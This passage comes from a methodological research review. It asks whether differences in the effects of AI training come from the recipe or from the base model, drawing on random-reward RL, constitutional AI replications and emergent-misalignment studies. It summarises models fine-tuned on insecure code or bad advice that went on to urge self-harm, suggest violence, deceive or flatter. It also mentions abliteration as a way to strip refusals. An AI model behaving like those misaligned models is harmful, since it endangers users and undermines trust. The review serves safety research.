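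Their own explanation is that stronger models suffer less from random marking. If c of the G responses in a group are correct, they measure the credit that correct responses lose, on average, when a coin replaces a proper marker. The loss comes to c(G − c)/G. With 16 responses it is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. This accounts nicely for the steadier training they saw in accurate models. It accounts less well for improvement, because the average credit that a coin gives to correct responses is zero whatever c is, and because the formula also yields 1.75 when only 2 of the 16 are correct. (A further theorem, about which kind of marking error dominates, does separate strong models from weak ones.)

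An appendix comparing the setups of earlier studies may be the most useful part of the paper for this report. Oertell and colleagues had found no consistent gain from random rewards. But they limited responses to 1,024 tokens, although Qwen2.5-Math can handle 4,096, trained on a different dataset, and used a fifth of Shao's learning rate and half the batch size. Chen and colleagues told the model to put its final answer in a box, which Shao's prompt did not. They call the published results "not directly comparable". So even the studies that used only Qwen, where differences between base models can't explain the results, had been comparing different versions of the treatment.

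In January 2026, Yan, Li and colleagues renewed the case for contamination in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, with evidence from inside the network. As Qwen2.5-Math trained on incorrect rewards, it became better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 but worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo became worse at both. The researchers traced Qwen's recovered answers to the middle layers by swapping activations between models, and they could strengthen or suppress the effect by scaling particular neurons there. This is good evidence that recall happens, but it is harder to judge how much of the total gain comes from recall. They classed as leaked the questions that Qwen had answered wrongly before training and correctly after it, which could include questions it had learned to answer in some other way. They also saw a small gain on an uncontaminated test, on the same questions whether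 the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, and tentatively attributed it to better formatting or to ability the model already had.

In August 2026 Clay and colleagues tested the effect of the prompts by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 varied requests from real users. The narrow set improved the model's mathematics. The broad set barely changed its score on one mathematics test and lowered its score on another. For OLMo 3, after supervised fine-tuning, the narrow set cut accuracy on grade-school problems from 86% to about 32% but left general knowledge and instruction-following nearly intact. The broad set severely degraded all three. Clay and colleagues interpret these results to mean that narrow training with random rewards sharpens whatever a model already does in that domain, for better or worse.

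This result gives some support to both explanations. The prompts are part of the training recipe, so a study with broad prompts and a study with narrow prompts used different versions of the treatment. With narrow prompts, the two models moved in opposite directions, as effect modification would predict. But Qwen and OLMo were trained on different prompts in both the broad and narrow conditions. For each model, the narrow set was also a hundred times smaller than the broad one, so its problems were repeated far more often, and Clay and colleagues think the repetition matters. Their rewards were also random numbers between 0 and 1, whereas the earlier studies used coin tosses.

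### Two checkpoints, one set of responses

None of these studies held the signal fixed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) did, using two checkpoints (saved copies) of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2. The early one comes from the end of the main phase of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens. The later one was trained on another 5 billion tokens from a curated mixture with more high-quality and task-focused text. The two have the same architecture and vocabulary, so either can be trained on the other's responses without conversion.

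Each checkpoint wrote four responses to each of 500 generated arithmetic word problems. Each response got a reward of 0 or 1 by coin toss, and incorrect responses stayed in the set. Each checkpoint then trained separately on each of the two sets, making a block of four runs. All runs in a block used the same table of coin tosses and the same starting values for the small set of added weights that training could change. There were 16 blocks, or 64 runs. Before training, the early checkpoint solved 2.5% of 200 new problems and the later one solved 13.5%. Their average gains in percentage points were as follows.

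| Responses written by | Early checkpoint learns | Later checkpoint learns |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | +2.9 | +13.7 |

A study that followed the usual practice would include only the diagonal, where each model trains on its own responses. The later checkpoint gains 13.1 points more than the earlier one on the diagonal. This is roughly the same-recipe comparison, and both the learner and the signal differ between the two cells. Comparing models within a row holds the signal fixed.

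Changing the learner first, which goes through the top right cell, attributes 4.5 − 0.6 = 3.9 points to the learner and 13.7 − 4.5 = 9.2 to the responses. Changing the responses first attributes 2.9 − 0.6 = 2.3 points to the responses and 13.7 − 2.9 = 10.8 to the learner. So the gap is mostly due to the responses in the first order and mostly due to the learner in the second, as with the invented recipes and models earlier. The two orders give different answers because better responses add 9.2 points for the later checkpoint and only 2.3 for the early one.

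Individual runs also varied widely around these averages. When the later checkpoint trained on the early one's responses, its final scores ranged from 1.5% to 80%. Nine of the 16 runs finished below the starting score, and the average gain of 4.5 points would have been about 0.4 without the single run that reached 80%. When the same checkpoint trained on its own responses, its final scores ranged from 10.5% to 57%. A laboratory that ran each cell only once could have reported almost any ranking of the four cells.

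Mao and colleagues planned six statistical tests, and only one, on the size of the change in either direction, survived correction for multiple testing. On the early checkpoint's responses, the later checkpoint's score moved by 13.6 points on average and the early one's by 1.8. The firmest finding is that the later checkpoint changes more in response to the same signal. It is less certain that it also improves more. The 95% interval for the learner's share includes zero on the early checkpoint's responses (−5.1 to 14.8 points) but not on the later one's (3.3 to 19.0 points).

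Then there is the scoring. These models sometimes answer a question, invent a new one and answer that too, and the main scoring rule can pick up a number from the invented part. A second rule, which the researchers chose before training but had not validated, reads only the text before the new question. Under it the early checkpoint starts at 41.5% and the later one at 14.5%, so the weaker model becomes the stronger. The gains change as well:

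| Responses written by | Early checkpoint learns | Later checkpoint learns |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | −12.7 | +23.9 |
| Later checkpoint | −20.3 | +24.8 |

On this measure the diagonal gap is 37.5 points. The learner accounts for either 36.6 or 45.1 of them, and the responses for 0.9 or −7.6 respectively. The gap had seemed to be split about evenly between learner and signal, but this way of reading the same outputs attributes almost all of it to the learner. This is partly a floor effect, since a model that starts at 2.5% can't show much harm, and random rewards seem to have harmed the early checkpoint considerably.

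Within each row of the experiment, both learners receive the same number of chance rewards for wrong answers, so the quality of a model's own responses can't by itself explain why they differ. Clipping can't explain the difference either, because the updates used none. The problems were newly generated, so the gains are unlikely to come from recall of a leaked test. Neither checkpoint is a Qwen, however, so Qwen's gains on MATH-500 may still be recall.

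The result may not generalize to ordinary reinforcement learning or to other checkpoints. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that improves starts writing better responses, and using stored responses removes that feedback. When Mao and colleagues let each checkpoint generate fresh responses as it trained, under a somewhat different recipe, random rewards raised the early checkpoint's score by 4.3 points on average and the later one's by 26.8. That later checkpoint, the same one used in the crossed experiment, had the largest average gain of the twelve they tried from that phase of training, which ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. If the crossed experiment had used a checkpoint from slightly later in training, the diagonal gap might have been small or negative.

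### Settings retuned for each model

When a laboratory retunes its settings for each model, the training recipe changes along with the model, as happened with Tülu 3. Chen and colleagues let the distilled Llama generate up to 8,192 tokens but otherwise copied their Qwen settings. That is reasonable for a model that reasons at length, but the gains in Llama and Qwen therefore came from slightly different training.

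Choosing not to retune also affects the comparison. Suppose that learning rate A cuts harmful responses by 30 points in M and 5 in N, while learning rate B cuts them by 10 in M and 28 in N. A study that fixes the rate at A would find that M responds much more than N, and one that fixes it at B would find the reverse. Each result is real effect modification for that version of the training, but it will mislead a reader who takes it to be about the method in general. With the better rate for each model, the reductions are 30 points in M and 28 in N, so the models barely differ.

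Mao and colleagues report a real example from a small side experiment that varied the number of responses per prompt. It compared the early checkpoint with one taken 50 billion tokens into the curated phase. With four responses per prompt, random rewards changed the early checkpoint's score by +7.5 points and the later one's by +13.8. With eight, the changes were +0.8 and −6.1. The later checkpoint's change was therefore 6.3 points better than the early one's with four responses and 6.9 points worse with eight. A study that used eight responses for the early checkpoint and four for the later would have reported a 13-point advantage for the later checkpoint. Each cell had only five runs and none of these differences was statistically significant after correction, so the results illustrate the danger but don't establish that the number of responses matters.

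Researchers can give two base models the same training by treating the tuning as part of the recipe. For example, the recipe might be to train once with each of five learning rates and keep the run with the best validation score. Two models that go through this procedure have had the same recipe, even if they end up with different learning rates, and any remaining gap between them is effect modification for the method as tuned. The list of settings, the budget and the selection rule have to be the same for both models. If a team tried forty settings on its own model and copied the winner to a competitor's, the models went through different procedures, and reporting "identical hyperparameters" will conceal the difference. Where the money allows, it is worth reporting the fixed-setting comparison next to the tuned one, because tuning can remove a gap that appears only with fixed settings.

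### A chat format that suits one model

Chat models are trained on conversations in a particular layout, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A model that has only been pretrained may never have been trained on that layout. Wu and colleagues found that using the official Qwen chat format sharply lowered the MATH-500 scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Reinforcement learning raised the scores again, but largely to the level the original models had reached without the format, so much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the layout.

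The same thing could easily happen in safety training. In an invented example, model N gives harmful answers to 20% of attack prompts in plain text and 40% in the chat format, because the chat markers disrupt its responses. Model M gives harmful answers to 20% in both formats. After training in the chat format, the rates are 20% for N and 18% for M. The effects are −20 and −2 points relative to the chat-format starting rates, so N looks far more responsive to training. But if each model's lowest starting rate is the baseline, the effects are 0 and −2 points.

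With the same layout for both models, the recipe is identical and the gap counts as effect modification, the modifier being familiarity with the layout. If each model gets the layout it knows, the gap shrinks, but now the prompts differ and a strict reader can object that the recipes do too. The objection seems weak when the two layouts do the same job, much as translating a questionnaire into the patient's language doesn't make it a different questionnaire. It can't be dismissed outright, because wrapping matters more than one would expect. Mao and colleagues trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint with random rewards on prompts made of meaningless random tokens. When an instruction to solve a maths problem surrounded the tokens, 16 of 32 runs moved by more than 10 points, up or down. With the tokens alone, none did. (The two sets of tokens also differed somewhat in how the researchers drew them.)

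As with the two controls for ACT, the right comparison depends on the question. For a developer who will release N in the chat format, the drop from 40% to 20% is real and worth having. Comparing N with a copy trained on harmless conversations in the same format would show what the safety data contributed. Reporting the starting score in both formats also helps, and takes two evaluations and no training.

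### When the base model is itself a product of the treatment

A developer can also try to make a model safer before safety training, by filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data. If models trained on filtered and unfiltered data then go through the same safety training, is filtering a version of the treatment, or does it produce a different base model?

It depends on when the treatment starts. If the treatment is everything that the developer does for safety, then filtering is part of the recipe, and "filter, then train" and "train only" are two versions. If the treatment is the safety training alone, the filtered model f and the unfiltered model u are two base models, and a difference between τ(k, f) and τ(k, u) is effect modification. Each choice is legitimate, and they are connected by an identity. Leaving out the expectation signs, with Y(0, m) for the untrained model,

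Y(k, f) − Y(k, u) = [Y(0, f) − Y(0, u)] + [τ(k, f) − τ(k, u)].

The left side is the effect of filtering when safety training follows. The first bracket is the effect of filtering alone, and the second is the effect modification.

Suppose safety training reduces the unfiltered model's harmful responses from 40% to 10%, and the filtered model's from 15% to 8%. Then τ is −30 for the unfiltered model and −7 for the filtered one. The filtered model is safer both before and after safety training. Filtering alone removed 25 points, and safety training then removed 23 fewer points than it did from the unfiltered model, so filtering lowered the final rate by 2 points (−25 + 23 = −2). A reader who treats the two as unrelated base models may miss this, report that the method hardly works on filtered models, and advise against filtering. Whether 2 points justify the cost of filtering is a fair question,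 but it is separate from whether the safety training works.

The OLMo-2 checkpoints allow the same calculation with measured values, if the 5 billion curated tokens count as the treatment. These tokens add good data, whereas a filter would remove bad data, and the outcome is arithmetic. The later checkpoint starts 11 points ahead on the main scoring rule. After ordinary reinforcement learning on random rewards, it finishes 33.5 points ahead, so its lead grows by 22.5 points. With correct rewards it finishes 17.4 points ahead, and its lead grows by only 6.4, partly because it has reached 99% and has almost no room to improve. How much the curated data appears to change the model's response to training therefore depends on which training follows. It also depends on the scoring rule, since under the second rule the later checkpoint starts 27 points behind.

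When filtering counts as part of the recipe, a repeated run must include pretraining. If f and u are fixed base models, new seeds for the safety training are enough to estimate each τ. Estimating the effect of filtering requires several pretraining runs with the filter and several without, because Chang and colleagues found that base models from the same corpus can differ noticeably after identical safety training. Repeating the safety training on one filtered model and one unfiltered model still compares only two pretraining runs.

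## Two comparisons in which recipe and model changed together

In constitutional AI, too, the base model writes much of its own training data, and the small replications of Anthropic's original experiment changed both the model and the procedure. Research on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow harmful fine-tuning, began with a comparison between large and small models that also changed both, but later experiments have partly separated their effects.

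### Constitutional AI step by step

Bai and colleagues published constitutional AI in December 2022 as a way to train a harmless assistant with far fewer human labels. An example from Zhang's replication shows how the first stage produces the answers that the model will imitate. A user admires the nerve of bank robbers and asks which were the most effective. The model starts to list famous robbers. It then generates a critique, which is that the question comes close to glorifying crime, and a rewritten answer that stresses the damage crime does to society.

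In the second stage, the model answers each prompt twice, and an AI system picks the less harmful answer based on a written principle. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices and then used PPO to train the model on the reward model's scores.

Zhang used 10,000 rewritten conversations for the first stage and 5,000 pairs of answers for the second. The attack success rates come from HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts. The abstract gives the fall in these rates as a relative 40.8% and names the wrong benchmark. Zhang measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of ten, and the average score fell from 6.05 to 5.46.

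Most of that loss came in the second turn, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28, compared with a fall from 6.84 to 6.63 in the first. Zhang suggests that the trained model scores lower because it refuses some toxic questions, but MT-Bench consists mainly of ordinary tasks, and refusals wouldn't obviously be more common in the second turn. The training data may matter more, since both stages trained the model on single-turn exchanges. The repeated farewells could also lower the second-turn score, because they stay in the conversation. Scoring the second turn after a first answer without farewells would test this without any new training.

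### What changed besides the size

The table sets the original experiment beside the two replications on small models.

| | Anthropic, 2022 | Llama 3-8B replication, 2025 | Self-critique study, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Anthropic's own, about 52 billion parameters | Llama 3-8B, tuned on the Alpaca-GPT4 instruction data | Four chat models of 7–9 billion parameters with refusals removed |
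| Training on rewritten answers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second-stage algorithm | PPO with a reward model | DPO | None |
| Feedback on pairs of answers | AI for harmlessness, people for helpfulness | GPT-4o, for harmlessness | None |
| Principles | Anthropic's list | Taken from Anthropic's published prompts | One critique instruction written for the study |
| Measure | Crowdworkers' comparisons | HEx-PHI and MT-Bench | Harmful answers to 90 HarmBench prompts |

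Zhang changed the principles less than any other part of the original recipe. Other laboratories may change them more, and the number of principles is a poor guide to how much a list covers. *C3AI* (2025) used a statistical analysis to select the most informative principles and made an effective constitution from 15 of 58.

The lack of human labels for helpfulness could explain some of the helpfulness that Zhang's model lost. Anthropic's second stage rewarded answers for being helpful as well as harmless. In Zhang's second stage, every prompt was toxic and GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer, so nothing favoured a useful reply. A 52-billion-parameter model might also have lost helpfulness under that training. According to Zhang, Anthropic's model lost some even with the human labels, but the two studies' measures are too different to show which model lost more.

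The change from PPO to DPO could have affected the repeated sentences. With PPO, the model keeps writing new answers and the reward model keeps scoring them, so repetition that grows during training can lower the score. With DPO on stored pairs, the model learns only from answers it wrote before the second stage began. If both answers in a pair end in the same string of farewells, the preference between them doesn't train the model to drop it.

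### Does the collapse show that small models can't improve themselves?

Zhang concludes that self-improvement, like mathematical ability, emerges only in larger models. The harmlessness results don't support this, since attacks succeeded much less often after training, and there is no common measure on which the larger model did better. The conclusion therefore depends on the collapse into repeated sentences, which the larger model reportedly avoided.

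Zhang traced that collapse to the first stage, where many of Llama's rewritten answers contained repeated emojis. The model picked up the pattern and began repeating whole sentences. The size explanation therefore combines a claim about the signal, that a small model writes worse training data, with a claim about the learner, that a small model learns worse from flawed data by mistaking repeated emojis for a pattern worth copying.

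The two explanations lead to different remedies. If the trouble lies in the data, a filter that deletes repeated emojis may be enough to let an 8-billion-parameter model go through constitutional AI without collapsing. The filter would then be part of a better version of the recipe. Zhang proposes this kind of cleaning but leaves it for later work. If the trouble lies in how small models learn, other minor flaws in the data would probably cause similar failures.

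Four further experiments would help:

- *A larger model with the same recipe.* Llama 3-70B would write and train on its own revisions, with GPT-4o still comparing the answers. If it also collapsed, small size couldn't be the whole explanation.
- *Llama 3-8B with cleaned revisions.* If the collapse disappeared, the flawed data would be a necessary part of the cause.
- *Exchanged revisions.* The 8B model would train on the 70B model's revisions, and the 70B model on the 8B model's. This separates writing bad data from learning badly from it.
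- *Llama 3-8B with Anthropic's second stage.* This would use a reward model, PPO and human labels for helpfulness, and show how much of the damage came from replacing them.

The first of these tests the size claim most directly, but two models from one family would still be weak evidence about small models in general. That broader claim would need several seeds and then other families. Testing the model from the first stage, when the emojis entered, would take less work than any of these experiments and could be done before them. It would show whether the repetition was already there before DPO.

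### One critique prompt on four small models

Chacón Menke and Tan compared models of similar size, so size can't explain why self-critique helped their Llama-based models more than Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. One of the Llama-based models, which learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, had no harmful answers left in several categories after it revised its responses. This is evidence that a model this small can criticise itself usefully, but it doesn't show that training on the revisions would work.

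The four models failed in different ways. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 mostly didn't identify an answer as harmful, and some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often identified the harm but added a warning and kept the harmful content. The DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama sometimes failed in one way and sometimes in the other.

Chacón Menke and Tan first removed each model's refusals with abliteration, a technique that suppresses one direction in the model's activations. This damaged some models more than others, which could explain part of what looks like effect modification by model family (they call it architecture) in these contrasts. On a test of everyday moral judgement, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the two Llama-based models lost less than one percentage point. After abliteration, Qwen2.5 nearly always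 answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong, but it still identified harm fairly well in multiple-choice questions.

So the self-critique may have failed on Qwen2.5 because abliteration had damaged the ability it needed, or because the critique prompt asked for that ability in the wrong format. A multiple-choice critique would help to decide between these. Gemma-2 is harder to explain this way, since it lost only 2 points on the moral test, though it lost 10 on recognising threats to physical health. It also went through a slightly different procedure. The other three models received a separate instruction to act as an ethical evaluator, which Gemma-2 doesn't support. (Pasting it into the user's message made Gemma's answers more harmful both before and after revision, so the missing instruction may not be what held it back.)

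### A harmful treatment that seemed weak in small models

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it behave badly on subjects unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves or suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Because this training is harmful, a larger effect is worse, but a weak result on another model raises the same question as a weak result from safety training.

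*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) reports that emergent misalignment from training on insecure code was strongest in large models such as GPT-4o and much less evident in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-7B. In June 2025, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner and colleagues) replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. According to Kaczér and colleagues, that line of work consistently produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, even when training could change only a tiny set of added weights. The weaker effect of insecure code in the Qwen models therefore did not show that smaller open models resist emergent misalignment in general.

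This refutes the claim that small models are resistant in general. The original difference between GPT-4o and the Qwen models on insecure code still stands, but it may not come from the models themselves. Outsiders can fine-tune GPT-4o only through OpenAI's service, so the training settings may have differed.

### Bad advice against insecure code on GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers at OpenAI tested the remaining combination, GPT-4o trained on bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set, with three seeds.

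All the sets of wrong advice produced similar degrees of misalignment, and all produced more than insecure code did. Correct advice produced none. Since the base model stayed the same, the gap between advice and code can't come from a difference between models. The researchers attribute it mainly to how they generated the advice, not to anything special about code. They also note that a model trained on code tends to answer in code, which their grader doesn't count as misaligned, so some of the gap may come from the test.

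All four combinations of data and model now had results, but from different teams. The OpenAI researchers used 44 questions and a stricter grader than Betley and colleagues did. Subtracting one team's rate from another's would therefore mix the effect of the training with that of the test.

The same researchers also varied the base model while keeping the data fixed. They repeated the fine-tuning on the helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so earlier safety training had apparently not protected the model. But when they used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one.

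They suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more when the model writes its own training answers, as it did in the film-quotation experiment. But the algorithm and the model changed together in this comparison, which used supervised fine-tuning with GPT-4o and reinforcement learning with o3-mini. Fine-tuning both versions of o3-mini on fixed bad answers would show whether the algorithm makes the difference.

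### The same advice written as code

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to separate the content of the training data from its format. In the bad medical data, a user asks whether a new exercise routine affects eligibility to donate blood and gets a wrong answer. In the rewritten version, the user asks for a function that decides eligibility, and the assistant writes one that follows the same wrong rule. Li and colleagues also rewrote a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences as code, and turned the insecure code into bad advice about programming.

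The code format produced an average of 52.5% less misalignment than the advice format. This is presumably a relative figure, so it doesn't show how many percentage points misalignment fell in each model. It does show that two data sets with nearly the same content can have very different effects on the same base model. A laboratory that described its data only as "bad medical advice" would therefore omit an important detail, the format.

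The content probably changed a little too. In the published example of insecure code turned into advice, the assistant leaves the same flaw in the program but adds a remark, absent from the original code, that fixing it would be "unnecessary fussiness". An assistant that dismisses a safety precaution may set a worse example than one that writes a flawed line without comment, so such remarks could account for some of the apparent effect of format. Removing them and retraining would be a simple way to check.

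The test questions also matter here. Li and colleagues measured how far each test prompt lay from the training data in the base model's activations. After training, the models gave worse answers to prompts that lay closer to the data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 pairs of model and data set. Before training, the correlation was close to zero (−0.07). Advice data may therefore score higher on the usual tests partly because those tests contain questions that resemble requests for advice.

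Bad advice and insecure code also seem to change a model differently inside. One common technique finds a "misalignment direction" in a trained model's activations and removes it. Li and colleagues trained Olmo-3.1-32B on bad medical advice, which made 4.48% of its answers misaligned. Removing the direction found in that model cut the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the same base model after training on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. The experiment wasn't perfectly matched, since Olmo went through the medical data three times and the insecure code once. But a difference in dose alone would hardly explain the increase, because removing a direction produced by a weaker dose of the same treatment should have lowered the rate at least a little.

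### Eight models and thirteen data sets

Domingues and colleagues ran a crossed design on a larger scale. Their benchmark, EMERGE, combines eight open models with 13 harmful data sets, giving 104 trained models, all with the same training settings and one seed each. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, on questions from outside each data set's subject. They express the change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

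Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a behaviour rises from 20% to 60% of answers, then Δ = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The table gives the average Δ over behaviours and data sets. The last two columns show how much the model picked up the behaviour it was trained on in a separate check, which used two data sets that directly teach hallucination (making up facts) and sycophancy.

| Model | Average Δ | Hallucination, when taught | Sycophancy, when taught |
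|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.995 | 0.675 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.974 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.831 | 0.455 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.479 | 0.832 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.672 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.930 | 0.535 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.010 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | −0.001 |

The amount of change has no clear relation to model size. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral changed most, and the 4- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 models are practically tied. The differences between models are fairly stable across data sets. When Domingues and colleagues ranked the eight models separately for each data set, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.80, though only 0.33 for one pair of data sets. This is decent evidence that the base model modifies the effect, because the data and settings were the same for all eight.

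The two models that look most resistant, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, may not have learned much from the training. They hardly picked up even the hallucination and sycophancy it taught directly, so there was little bad behaviour to spread to other subjects. This check is coarse, with only 23 hallucination questions and 71 sycophancy questions. Domingues and colleagues offer a likely reason for Qwen3.8-27B's result. Their recipe adds small trainable weights to the attention layers, but this model uses full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, and the recipe added none to the corresponding parts of the other 48. The same recipe was therefore probably a much weaker treatment for this model than for the others. Training it until it learned the taught behaviour, then testing it again, would show whether it is really resistant.

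Ministral's high score may partly reflect confused answers, because the model lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability. It also became worse after training on *secure* code (Δ = 0.275), while none of the other harmless control runs exceeded 0.090. For this model, some of the damage attributed to insecure code may therefore come from training on code of any kind.

Which model changed more also depends on the scale here. Deception rose by 35.3 percentage points in Gemma-3-12B and by 27.3 in Ministral, but Ministral has the larger Δ (0.641 against 0.587) because it deceived more often to begin with and so had less room to get worse.

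### How much depends on the questions, the judge and the threshold

Many earlier studies used the eight open questions from Betley and colleagues, which can miss changes in a model's behavior. Averaged over the eight models, insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on these questions, while incorrect financial advice produced 0.18. Testing the models only with insecure code and these questions would have made them seem immune, even though insecure code did change them, with a Δ of 0.18 for discrimination. For 21% of the pairs of data sets, the eight questions and the full benchmark give different results for which one is worse. Their rankings of the models are more similar, with a correlation of 0.88.

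Choosing a different judge or threshold mattered less within EMERGE. Two AI judges from different companies ranked the eight models in the same order. Domingues and colleagues also tried 15 combinations of coherence and misalignment thresholds, and only neighbours in the middle of the ranking swapped places. Each model's average Δ typically varied by 3% to 12%, excluding Qwen3.8-27B, whose Δ is too close to zero for a percentage to mean much.

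That stability helps with comparisons inside the benchmark, where the same judges score every model, but it helps less with comparisons between papers. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work in which rescoring the same answers with another judge or threshold substantially changed the reported rate. The two judges might also share mistakes. Each agreed only moderately with a human annotator, at about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

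### Defences at two sizes

Kaczér and colleagues tested ways to prevent emergent misalignment during fine-tuning. One was inoculation prompting with the instruction "You are an evil, malicious assistant". It prevented emergent misalignment effectively in a 32-billion-parameter model but less effectively in a 7-billion-parameter one.

Because the instruction was the same at both sizes, this looks like effect modification, with the larger model benefiting more, as people often expect. But comparing two models can't establish that size is the reason. The larger model may follow the instruction more faithfully, and so connect the bad behaviour with the instruction instead of adopting it everywhere. A first test would be to measure how strongly each model acts out the evil role before any fine-tuning.

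The same study also tested several versions of a common defence, which mixes safe examples into the harmful data. When Kaczér and colleagues chose the safe examples at random from a set of harmless conversations, the defence had a mediocre effect and made answers less coherent. They then chose examples that deliberately misaligned models predicted much less accurately than an aligned model did. Many of these were refusals, which also made ordinary answers less coherent, so they filtered the refusals out. The final version gave the best overall results of any defence they tried. "Mixing in safe data" therefore covers at least one mediocre treatment and one good one, and a laboratory that tried only random examples might have wrongly blamed its model for the weak result.

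The defences' effectiveness also depended on the training algorithm. Adding an "evil" direction to the activations during training worked well with supervised fine-tuning, but with reinforcement learning it could stop the model from learning its task at all.

For emergent misalignment, it is now reasonably certain that the data account for much of the apparent resistance of small open models, because researchers changed the data while keeping the models fixed. The models differ too, but the size of the difference still depends on how well each one learned from the training. The original gap between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 on insecure code remains unexplained, and EMERGE can't explain it because it includes neither model. The constitutional AI replications haven't yet varied the recipe and the model separately. Until somebody runs Zhang's recipe on a larger Llama, or a cleaned version of the recipe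 on the same Llama, the collapse is evidence only about one recipe on one 8-billion-parameter model.

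## Experiments that separate the two explanations

Running Zhang's recipe on a larger Llama would fill only one empty cell in the table of recipes and base models. To fill them all, researchers can use a crossed design, in which they apply every version to every base model, repeat each pairing with several seeds, and test a copy of each base model that received none of the versions as its control. EMERGE crossed data sets with base models in this way but used only one seed per pairing, so an unusual result could come from the pairing itself or from random variation between runs.

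### The full crossed design

Write d for the change in the harmful-response rate, relative to the control, after one run of version k on base model m with seed r. The standard statistical model divides it into five parts:

d(k, m, r) = μ + αₖ + βₘ + γₖₘ + εₖₘᵣ.

- μ is the average effect over all versions and base models. It answers whether this kind of training helps at all.
- αₖ is how far version k departs from that average, taken over the base models. It answers whether one version is generally better.
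- βₘ is how far base model m departs from the average, taken over the versions. It answers whether some models respond more to everything.
- γₖₘ is the interaction, meaning whatever the pairing of k and m adds beyond the other terms. It answers whether the best version depends on the model.
- εₖₘᵣ is seed noise, the departure of one run from the average for its pairing.

The first four terms add up to τ(k, m). By convention, the α's and the β's each sum to zero, and the γ's sum to zero along every row and column.

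The two explanations don't correspond neatly to α and β. Versions are irrelevant only if every α *and* every γ is zero, and effect modification is absent only if every β and every γ is zero. The interaction therefore belongs to both explanations. The invented laboratories show why this matters. Recipe K on model M gave −30 points and L on N gave −5, and four ways of filling the other two cells lead to these terms:

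| Filling | μ | α for K | β for M | γ for K on M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the recipe matters | −17.5 | −12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the model matters | −17.5 | 0 | −12.5 | 0 |
| Only L on N fails | −23.75 | −6.25 | −6.25 | +6.25 |
| Only K on M works | −11.25 | −6.25 | −6.25 | −6.25 |

The terms for L and N have the same size and opposite signs. In the last two rows, α and β are identical, so a researcher who reported only α and β would describe two very different situations in the same words ("K is somewhat better, and M responds somewhat more"). The sign of the interaction distinguishes the two situations. These results apply to differences in percentage points, and the interaction may vanish or appear on another scale.

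With three versions, four base models and three seeds, the design needs 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 trained runs. Untouched base models used as controls need no further training, but controls trained on harmless data need three seeds per base model, which adds 4 × 3 = 12 runs. Researchers should test either kind of control thoroughly, because an error in one control shifts every effect measured on that base model and cannot be distinguished from a β.

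The analysis estimates one average, two free version terms, three free base-model terms and six free interactions from the 36 results, which leaves 24 degrees of freedom for estimating seed noise. The interactions are harder to estimate than the differences between versions. With the standard deviation of 9.1 points from the earlier invented example of five seeds, the difference between two versions, averaged over the four models, has a standard error of 3.7 points. To see whether that difference is larger on M than on N, researchers have to subtract one difference from another using only three runs per cell, which raises the standard error to 10.5 points. An interaction of 25 points would probably show up, but one of 10 points probably would not, so failing to find one would be very weak evidence that no interaction of that size exists.

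Researchers can test all the interactions at once with a likelihood-ratio test, which compares the model's fit with and without γ to see whether γ improves it by more than chance would. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) does this for base models and data sets in a neighbouring field, which traces a model's behaviour to its training examples. But a small overall interaction can hide a large one in a single cell. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) varied the software wrapped around a model instead of its training, and the interaction between model and wrapper accounted for 0.5% of the variance in safety. Such shares are small partly because each outcome is a single safe or unsafe answer, which varies a great deal by itself. Yet for one model on one benchmark, the wrapper changed the safety score by as much as 47.5 points. Papers should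 therefore report every cell alongside the summary.

### How many seeds and how many models

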